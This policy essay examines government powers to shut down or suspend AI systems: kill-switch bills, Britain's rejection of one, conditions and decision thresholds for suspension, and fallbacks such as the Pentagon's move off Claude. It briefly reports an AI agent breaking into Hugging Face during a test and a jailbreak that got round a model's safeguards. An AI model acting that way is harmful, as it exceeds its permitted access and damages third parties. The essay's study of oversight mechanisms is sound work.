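The clearest American rule, OMB's memorandum M-25-21, covers the government's own use of AI. Issued in April 2025, it gave agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't comply. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if applying it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

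That waiver is reasonable, since stopping a system can itself hurt people, but it also gives the agencies most dependent on a system the best excuse for keeping it. The gaps Brookings found in agencies' safeguard records make it hard for an outsider to tell whether agencies are following the rule. They don't prove that agencies should have stopped those uses, because an agency may have done the work and failed to report it. The memorandum governs agencies and gives them no power over a supplier's other customers.

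The federal government can sometimes restrict a model at its source by other means, as it did through export controls in June 2026. Several politicians want a power designed for this. On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance work on creating an AI kill switch, one of the initiatives Feldgoise and colleagues refer to. An executive order can direct state agencies to work on a kill switch, but a lasting duty on private companies would normally need a statute.

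In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, co-introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would require companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Feldgoise and colleagues also mention a Senate bill, S. 5417, and legislation from Representative Thomas Kean, a Republican, and note that some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown. An opinion article from Lieu's office also describes reporting deadlines, including seven days to inform a federal department of an incident and 48 hours for the department to notify Congress of the most serious ones. The bills were still proposals in mid-November, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current session.

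*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. This objection and the Brown paper's complaint about implementation suggest that legislators have so far settled on the idea of a switch without working out most of what would make one usable.

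The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as the danger. The concern has some merit, because a mechanism that can stop a model everywhere would be an attractive target for a hostile government, and the more hospitals and benefits offices rely on the model, the more damage a false shutdown order could do. But suppliers can already shut down the models they host, so part of this risk exists without any new law. Legislators could limit the rest by requiring two separate authorities to confirm a broad order and by preferring switches that stop one customer's system at a time.

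### Why Britain refused a switch

British legislators tried to add a similar power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with protecting essential services. In *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the Labour MP proposed that regulations could give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they use, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the proposal. Computer Weekly describes it as a response to catastrophic risks to life, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment with the same aim and called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

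The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September 2026, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was blunter. He expects Britain to be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US" whether or not it has a switch, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays the BBC's report.

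This is a good argument against expecting a British switch to protect Britain from every dangerous model, but a weaker one against having a switch at all. If an agent running in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals, shutting it down there could stop or at least slow the attack, even if the same model remains available abroad. A power over British data centres would also cover machines that no foreign government has a duty to switch off for Britain's benefit.

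The proposal's breadth is a better reason to doubt it. A data centre may hold hospital and bank records alongside the AI system that has gone wrong, so an order to close the building could cause a second emergency. Ministers would need to know who runs which systems, and be able to order the narrowest measure that works. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the further objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. Otherwise, a minister might have the power to stop a system that the country could not tolerably do without.

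Without the switch, ministers could still use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary emergency regulations, which could probably require a data centre to shut down. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. But nobody has tested these powers on an AI system, and drafting regulations during an attack would be worse than following a procedure prepared in advance.

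The government made some concessions to its critics in October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, though plans for using it were still being developed. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the bill, intended to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Further regulations and an industry consultation are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

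In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a foreign model, that model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under British law. Smith worries that developers will respond by releasing their models later in Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Those figures don't show how much of the delay regulation caused, but they do suggest that a country with no leading developer of its own risks more delayed or withheld models with each new demand it makes of foreign developers. The power to find out what went wrong in a hospital's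 AI system probably justifies more of that risk than the power to turn off whole data centres.

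## When suspension is justified

A government with the power to suspend an AI system still has to decide when to use it. Stopping a faulty system protects the people it would have harmed, while stopping a sound one hurts the people it was serving. Officials may have to choose before they have all the information, as Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at Berkeley, points out in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

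### Eight conditions

A suspension is easiest to defend if it has:

1. a trigger that somebody defined in advance
2. evidence strong enough for what is at stake
3. the narrowest scope that works
4. a lawful decision-maker whom people can identify
5. a usable fallback
6. a time limit
7. review by someone independent
8. a stated test for switching the system back on.

Officials who set the trigger for suspension in advance can't tailor it to target a company they dislike, or keep raising it to spare a minister embarrassment. In the hypothetical benefits office, nine successful appeals in a month over the same cause make a good trigger because anyone can count them. A trigger is much harder to write for failures nobody has seen yet. Under Ted Lieu's proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct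 by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

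Vaguer criteria for suspension cover more incidents but leave officials with more to decide under pressure. In November 2026 California's governor recommended a power to order shutdowns in an "emergency", and three members of Congress outlined a bill with a similar power against "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither proposal has yet specified what evidence would be enough to justify an order. One compromise is to list measurable triggers and add a general clause for unforeseen incidents, with a shorter time limit on orders that rely on that clause.

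The evidence for a suspension should be stronger when the suspension would do more damage. Pausing one office's priority flag for a day needs little more than reasonable suspicion, while stopping a model worldwide needs much stronger evidence. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed the discovery of a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said it had exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

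According to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, the government presented its evidence verbally, so outsiders could not tell who was right. Officials had reason to be cautious, since a full description of a jailbreak also explains how to use it. But they should still have put the evidence in writing and shown it only to a few cleared people. Maldonado also wants the government to show that the dangerous ability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. If it is, the suspension prevents very little harm.

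EU law already requires public measures to be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that a measure counts as necessary only if no "less restrictive yet equally effective means" exists. Officials therefore don't have to choose a narrower measure that works less well. Maldonado argues that a narrower measure was available in June, since the settlement let about 100 vetted American institutions use Mythos 5 again. This argument is fairly persuasive, but the settlement took more than two weeks to negotiate, and officials might not have been able to arrange it immediately. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, points out that the broad order hurt people who defend computer networks.

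A company needs to know that an order is lawful, and the public needs to know whom to blame if it was a mistake. Both are hard to know when officials apply an old law to a new technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog doubts that export-control law covers access to a hosted model. One argument for covering it is that foreigners could train a copy on the model's answers. The essay replies that export rules do not treat handing over a compiled program as releasing its source code, even if the recipient could extract some of that code with a lot of work. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory plausible but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that the House did not think existing law clearly covered it.

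The fallback has to be free of the suspected fault. If the office's application is missing some claimants' earlier records, human sorters won't see them either, so switching off the model would slow everyone's claims without correcting the error.

A suspension order could expire on a set date unless a second official renews it in writing. Without a time limit, a temporary suspension can easily become permanent because nobody acts to end it. Requiring written renewal allows for investigations that take longer than expected, whereas automatic renewal would make the limit meaningless. The limit could exclude any days on which the supplier is late with evidence, so that the supplier doesn't gain by withholding it.

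An official who has stopped a system will be reluctant to admit that stopping it was a mistake, so someone else should review the decision. It is hard to find a reviewer who understands the system and works for neither the supplier nor the government. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's first appeal goes to the Secretary who issued the order, and it fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

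The supplier also has to know what to fix. Maldonado complains that the June settlement left no published standard for what had satisfied the government. Such a standard can't require proof that a model has no jailbreaks, because nobody could provide that proof. The benefits office has an easier task. It could test the system on 600 randomly chosen urgent claims and restore it if it marks none of them as routine. That result would give 95% confidence that the system misses no more than one urgent claim in 200, which is the office's limit.

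The AI Kill Switch Act meets some of the eight conditions:

| Condition | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of covered incident, all outside testing |
| Evidence | The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof |
| Narrowest measure | Action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" |
| Decision-maker | The Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
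| Fallback | Officials writing the rules must consider moves to a backup or earlier version, but no user has to have one |
| Time limit | None |
| Independent review | The D.C. Circuit, if the company petitions within 60 days |
| Restoration test | None |

### How sure an official has to be

Suppose officials suspect a fault and need *T* days to investigate it. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *h* the harm it does each day if it is, *c* the extra harm each day of running on the fallback, and *k* the one-off cost of switching. If they leave the system running, the expected harm is *p·h·T*. If they suspend it, the cost is *k* + *c·T*, whether or not the fault is real. So they should suspend if

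*p·h·T* > *k* + *c·T*

Dividing both sides by *h·T* gives the threshold, the probability above which suspending is the better choice:

*p\** = (*k* + *cT*)/(*hT*)

Suppose the benefits office puts the harm from a fault at €500,000 a day and the cost of switching at €200,000, and the review takes 20 working days. If former sorters can return at short notice, running without the system does only €50,000 of extra harm a day. The threshold is then

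*p\** = (200,000 + 50,000 × 20)/(500,000 × 20) = 12%

If the office has only its 20 remaining sorters, and the growing backlog does €400,000 of harm a day, the threshold is

*p\** = (200,000 + 400,000 × 20)/(500,000 × 20) = 82%

An office with a poor fallback must be nearly certain that the AI system is faulty before suspending it. If the resulting backlog caused €490,000 of harm a day, the required certainty would reach 100%, and even proof of the fault would not justify suspension.

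The fallback also affects how long claimants wait for help. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that the system has started mishandling hospital records, and that this fault raises the average number of successful appeals about them from two a month to eight. Six such appeals in a month are about ten times as likely with the fault as without it, which raises the probability of a fault from 2% to about 17%. Nine are about 650 times as likely, which raises it to about 93%. The office with the good fallback can suspend the system after six appeals, while the office with the poor one has to wait for nine. At eight appeals a month, the extra three take about eight working days to arrive, during which the fault does €4 million of harm.

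The same reasoning helps with restoration. After the office has switched, it has already spent *k*, so each day it only has to compare *p·h* with *c*. It should keep the system off while *p* is above *c/h*, which is 10% with the good fallback and 80% with the poor one. (This assumes that switching back costs little.)

Officials can also use the rule to compare a narrow measure with a broad one. Suppose that hiding only the priority flag would prevent 90% of the harm and cost €50,000 upfront plus €20,000 a day. Over 20 days, its net benefit would be *p* × €9 million minus €450,000. Stopping the whole system, with the good fallback, would have a net benefit of *p* × €10 million minus €1.2 million. The full stop is better only if *p* is above 75%, so at lower probabilities the office should hide the flag and leave the rest running.

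Most justified suspensions may turn out to have been unnecessary. If the office with the good fallback suspends a system 100 times, each time with a 20% probability of a fault, it will find no fault about 80 times. The 100 suspensions cost €120 million and prevent about €200 million of harm, so the office was right each time, although a newspaper that counts the 80 false alarms will probably disagree.

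### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that officials may trade any harm against any cost, but the law forbids some of these trades, so the rule can help only with choosing among lawful options. If a system unlawfully discriminates against disabled claimants, the office may not keep using it in that way merely because overtime for human sorters would cost more. But claimants also have a right to the benefits they are owed, so the office has to find a lawful way to keep processing claims.

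Some harm is irreversible. The office can make up a late payment with interest, but it can't undo an eviction or a death. A daily average hides this difference. One answer is to pause a system for a day or two on any credible sign that it could kill somebody, while staff investigate. This works only if the fallback doesn't also put lives at risk.

The estimates also tend to come from people with an interest in the answer. A supplier will probably exaggerate the harm of suspending its system, and a campaign group may exaggerate the harm of leaving it on. The office can measure the harm of running on the fallback by trying the fallback in advance. It can also check whether the disagreement would change the decision. If one side puts *c* at €50,000 and the other at €150,000, the threshold is between 12% and 32%, so an office that thinks a fault is 40% likely should suspend either way.

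Sometimes the best evidence on whether a suspension was justified is available only after it begins. For example, the office might not be able to confirm that the system caused a run of errors until the errors stop. It can learn more by continuing to send claims to the suspended system, hiding the output from caseworkers, and comparing it with what the sorters decide. Even then, if the suspension prevented harm, there are no victims to point to, so reviewers should judge the official on what was known at the time.

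### Precaution or proof

People who favour precaution would stop a system on reasonable suspicion and make its supplier show it is safe. Others would leave it running until someone proves it does harm. Nitzberg suggests an extreme form of precaution, in which AI chips would stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to requiring proof, since the Secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that an incident has occurred. The Secretary would also write rules that might require companies to be able to slow or restrict a system on evidence of a "credible risk".

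Aviation regulators face the same choice whenever a new type of aircraft crashes. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a narrow measure, a directive identifying existing procedures that crews could use if this happened (U.S. House of Representatives hearing memo, 2019). The directive did not mention the software (Aerospace America, 2019). The FAA then predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed the fault.

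On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA waited for evidence linking the two crashes and grounded it on 13 March, after most other countries. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated, could not understand why the FAA hadn't grounded the aircraft after its own analysis. The committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" (Kaji, Maile and Stoddart, 2020, *Lawmakers fault Boeing, FAA following 737 Max investigation*).

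The FAA also relied on Boeing, which had a stake in the outcome. The House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that its own employees did some of the certification work, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. If a regulator will not act without proof, the company that holds the proof has a reason to hide it.

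In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded aircraft with that type of panel the next day, before it knew why the panel had come off. It let each aircraft fly again after an inspection, and the grounding lasted 20 days, compared with 619 for the earlier 737 MAX grounding. The suspension was quick and narrow, with a clear test for lifting it, though nobody can know whether it prevented a crash.

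The decision rule, applied to money alone, would probably have kept the 737 MAX flying in 2019. The grounding is associated with about $20 billion in direct costs, or $32 million a day. The two crashes killed 346 people and came 132 days apart. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators used, crashes at that rate do about $13 million of harm a day. The comparison is crude because the $20 billion includes fines and compensation, but few people would accept the conclusion even with better figures. Passengers expect an airliner to meet a minimum standard of safety whatever it costs, and the rule leaves out rights of this kind.

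Grounding an aircraft costs a lot of money but puts few people in danger, because most passengers can take another flight, so grounding is the cautious choice. When a hospital or a benefits office stops using an AI system, stopping may itself hurt people, and it is often unclear which choice is more cautious. A state that wants to take a precautionary approach to AI therefore needs good fallbacks first. Without them, its officials will end up demanding something close to proof of harm before they suspend a system, even if they favour precaution in principle.

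### How officials can abuse the power

Frazier and Klaassen's question about who would order a shutdown is partly about motive, since an official might suspend a system to punish its supplier. Judge Lin found that the government's earlier measures against Anthropic had punished the company for criticism, so it was natural to suspect the June order too. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order publicly. On the other hand, the jailbreak reportedly came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want it punished. The best test for retaliation is to look for other systems with the same fault and ask why the government did not act against them.

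The same test helps identify suspensions meant to censor. Suppose a government suspends a chatbot a month before an election, saying the chatbot gives false answers about ministers. If an independent body puts the same 500 questions to several chatbots and finds that the suspended one makes no more mistakes than the others, the stated reason is probably not the real one. Even a real accuracy problem would rarely justify suspending the whole chatbot, because the supplier could restrict its answers about the election instead.

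Public fear can make a shutdown attractive even when the evidence is weak. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that such fears could normalize emergency powers before any emergency occurs.

Officials can also abuse the power by refusing to use it. A department that has promised savings will be reluctant to admit that the system doesn't work, and Australia continued with Robodebt for years after tribunals had rejected its method. Companies have similar incentives. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that even if a kill switch were easy to build, people would hesitate to use it because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage.

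In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch argues that the US government should stop using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because of severe and foreseeable harms, particularly the sexual exploitation of children. Those harms come mainly from the public's use of Grok to make images, so removing it from government offices would prevent them only by putting pressure on xAI. That may be a good reason not to buy Grok, but it is a weaker reason for an emergency suspension unless the agencies' own use is also dangerous.

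Published reasons make both kinds of abuse harder. Rozenshtein calls the June order "standardless", and its legal basis was not public when he wrote. Maldonado wants companies to receive written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. Officials could keep the details of a jailbreak secret while publishing the law they relied on, the systems covered and the test for lifting the suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline. If a dishonest official publishes false reasons, a court or journalist can compare them with the evidence.

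A *sunset date*, on which an order or law expires unless renewed, makes officials or legislators decide again whether it is still necessary. It gives little protection if officials renew orders by habit, or if a supplier loses most of its customers before the first order expires. The law that creates the power to suspend should therefore have a sunset date, as should each order made under it. Legislators could then review every suspension so far before deciding whether to renew the power.

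Court review is the strongest check on an unlawful order, but it is slow. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after suing, which is fast for a court. The June shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so an equally fast ruling would have come only two days before it ended and would mostly have affected the next suspension. Judges may also defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company can petition the court, so a hospital that lost its system could not, nor could someone harmed by a system the Secretary had decided to leave running.

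Requiring officials to explain inaction would partly fill this gap. When a trigger is reached, the responsible official should have to suspend the system or publish, within, say, five working days, the reasons for leaving it on, including the estimates of *p*, *h*, *c* and *k*.

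## Continuity capacity: keeping services running without the system

Officials who leave a faulty system running often do so because the service would collapse without it. *Continuity capacity* is the tested ability to keep a public function running at an acceptable level on a fallback. A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the main system stops, such as trained staff, a simple rule or another company's model.

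Backups, service guarantees and untested exit plans are cheaper than continuity capacity, but they don't ensure that a service can keep running without its system. A backup preserves an office's files and settings but can't sort new claims. A guarantee of 99.9% availability still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and a supplier that breaks it usually owes the customer a discount rather than a working system. Until somebody has tried an exit plan, nobody knows whether the replacement accepts the office's data or whether the people named in the plan still work there.

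### How long a service can wait

Continuity planners call the longest stoppage a function can withstand its *maximum tolerable outage*, and the time it takes to resume its *recovery time*. These are close to the *L* and *S* used earlier to measure dependence. *Degraded service* is the lower standard an office accepts until then. The benefits office might decide to identify every urgent claim within two days and let routine claims wait three weeks. It should decide this in advance, because otherwise the standard will be whatever it manages during the outage.

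Suppose a larger office receives 10,000 cases a day and its system stops for 18 days. That is about as long as the interruption that began in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The fallback handles 5,000 cases a day, leaving another 5,000 unprocessed, so 90,000 are waiting when the system returns. If the office can then process 11,000 a day, 1,000 more than it receives, it needs 90 days to clear the backlog, and the outage causes delays for 108 days in total. If it could process only 10,000 a day, the backlog would never shrink.

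If the office takes cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is nine days, because a case that arrives on day nine has 45,000 others ahead of it and the fallback needs nine days to clear them. With a fallback that runs at half speed, the longest wait is always about half the length of the outage. An office whose cases can't wait more than five days could therefore survive a ten-day outage with this fallback, but only a five-day outage without one.

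The office could add staff during the outage or after it. The last column below is in case-days, where one case-day is one case waiting for one day.

| | Cases waiting at the peak | Days to clear them | Total waiting, in case-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90,000 | 90 | 4.9 million |
| Fallback handles 7,500 a day instead of 5,000 | 45,000 | 45 | 1.4 million |
| Spare capacity afterwards is 2,000 a day instead of 1,000 | 90,000 | 45 | 2.8 million |

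Each improvement requires processing 45,000 extra cases, but doing that work during the outage prevents far more waiting because it stops the queue from building up. The drawback is that fallback staff have to be in place on the first morning, whereas the office can recruit clean-up staff after the system fails.

### What can take over

| Fallback | What it needs beforehand | Main weakness | How to test it |
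|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | People who still do the work regularly and will come when called | Slow, and skills fade | Work a day without the system and count cases and errors |
| Simple rules | A short list of criteria, in ordinary software or on paper | Miss cases that nobody foresaw | Run them on old cases with known answers |
| Second supplier | A contract, a working connection, security approval | May fail together with the first | Send it a share of the live work every week |
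| Open-weight model on public computers | The weights, suitable machines, engineers | Usually weaker than the best hosted models | Run the service on it at full load for a day |

Two weak fallbacks, such as a small staff and a simple rule, can work well together. The benefits office's 20 remaining sorters can read 1,000 of the 4,000 claims that arrive each day. Suppose 400 of those daily claims are urgent. If the sorters read 1,000 claims at random, they will see about 100 urgent ones. If a rule first picks out 1,000 claims that mention a hospital stay, an eviction or no income, and these include 90% of the urgent ones, the sorters will see 360.

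The rule still misses 40 urgent claims a day, so the office should not rely on it for long. It also works only if the claim form has boxes for this information that ordinary software can read. An office that relies on a model to read free text may have removed those boxes years ago.

### Whether staff keep the skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that people get worse at work they have shared with AI. It covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The study compares examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction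 and 22.4% after.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomized, and in the later period doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even when they used AI. The patients or the workload may have changed too, in which case loss of skill explains only part of the drop.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who worked without one, and were not clearly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than people who let it write the code. The experiment was short and small, and it measured how well people learned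 a new skill, not whether they lost skills they already had.

Neither study examined work like sorting benefit claims, but together they suggest two ways an office could lose its staff fallback without losing any staff. Sorters who once worked by hand may lose the skill, and those who arrived after the system may never have learned it. The office can check by having each sorter work without the system one day a fortnight and recording their speed and errors. If the average has fallen from 50 claims a day to 35, the 20 sorters can handle only 700 claims a day, and the continuity plan should use that number. The practice days may also help sorters keep the skill, though the office would have to track the results over time to find out.

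### When two suppliers fail together

If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or less than an hour a year.

Now suppose half of each one's downtime has a shared cause. Both are down for that reason 0.5% of the time. Each is also down independently for another 0.5% of the time, but those failures overlap only 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of the time. The total is about 0.5%, or 44 hours a year, so the second supplier has halved the office's downtime rather than cutting it a hundredfold as the office expected. A third supplier exposed to the same cause would barely reduce it further. A paper rule or a trained sorter may be much worse at the work, but doesn't share that cause.

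The average also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. An office can probably cope with 44 separate one-hour outages in a year, but one 18-day outage every ten years produces the same average.

An office's main model and its backup might fail together because one cloud company hosts both, one integrator's application connects to both, or one home government can order both suppliers to stop. Also, if a popular model disappears, thousands of its customers will try the same two or three alternatives at once, and those suppliers may ration access. An office should therefore pay its second supplier for reserved capacity as well as an account.

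Both models can also share failures of judgement. If both misread the same kind of medical letter and an audit finds the fault in one, switching to the other will not correct it. Running both on the same past claims would show how often they make the same mistakes.

### Why switching takes months

Replacing one model with another can take minutes. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Nearly all the delay in switching comes from what people have built around the old model.

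Staff usually write and adjust prompts, the instructions they give a model, by trial and error on one model, and the same wording may work badly on another. Rebuilding the integrations takes longer. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Palantir's Maven platform for intelligence analysis and targeting relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Data formats cause problems for both inputs and outputs. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* notes that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed in, and an application that expects a score from 1 to 10 may stop working if the new model answers "fairly urgent".

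The replacement must then go through security approval and testing. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". The office must also repeat its audit, because the old results apply to the old model. Kahn worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

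An office can do most of the work of switching models ahead of time. It can keep its prompts, logs and test claims in formats it controls, get a second model approved, and send that model a small share of the work each week. When it has to switch, it can increase the second model's share instead of starting from nothing.

### How long real switches took

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is probably the best-documented switch so far. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they might be on one software provider, according to Fortune (2026). *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* predicted that the switch would take three months or longer, while the head of one government contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18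 months.

The move took about seven months. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving military operations in Iran to other models (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). By 10 September about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, Michael told reporters, and Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes that this was more than a month after the deadline in the 180-day removal order.

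Seven months may overstate the technical difficulty, because some staff delayed the transition, either because they preferred Claude or because they expected a settlement. But the Pentagon had money, orders from its leadership and several companies eager to help, which an ordinary ministry would not have. Claude also kept working during the transition. If Anthropic's models had stopped on the first day, the military would have had to rely on whatever other tools it had, and some staff were already using Excel to search large datasets in March.

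Michael, who has an obvious interest in saying so, now says that relying on one model was a mistake whether or not there was a dispute, and that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Another official told Vincent that Claude at home does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That official blamed missing connections to email and other software more than the quality of the government's models, which again suggests that integrations matter at least as much as the model.

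The same ban affected civilian agencies very differently. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers moved to other companies' coding tools, which a spokesman said went "easily". The State Department's internal chatbot already ran on several models, so officials only had to remove Claude. The Office of Personnel Management had barely started using Claude. NASA had two chatbots that relied on it, with no clear substitute. The health department cut off access at once, before telling its divisions to work out what depended on it. Most of these accounts come from the agencies themselves, but the differences are unsurprising, because a programmer can open another tool the same afternoon, while a system with Claude built into it has to be rebuilt.

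### Open-weight models as a fallback

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights are the best tool for sovereign control because no supplier can take them away. Grogan also thinks open models already perform as well as commercial ones at most tasks.

The argument about withdrawal is right, but the claim about performance is too strong. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several such estimates in *Open-weight models*. Government testers have published others, including AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

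| Tester and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

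The gap has no clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate has grown slightly from about three months in October 2025, while AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

A six-month lag matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91% of graduate-level science questions correctly, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. Summarising a benefit claim is probably easier than those tasks. Governments also often run old models. NASA's 2025 inventory, for example, lists Claude Sonnet 3.5,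 which dates from 2024. An agency like that could get a better model by switching to a recent open-weight one.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for many offices. At one byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 need 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips that CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 20 of them, and processing claims takes additional memory. Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, has 975 billion weights, according to the investor Tunguz, and would need seven chips for its weights.

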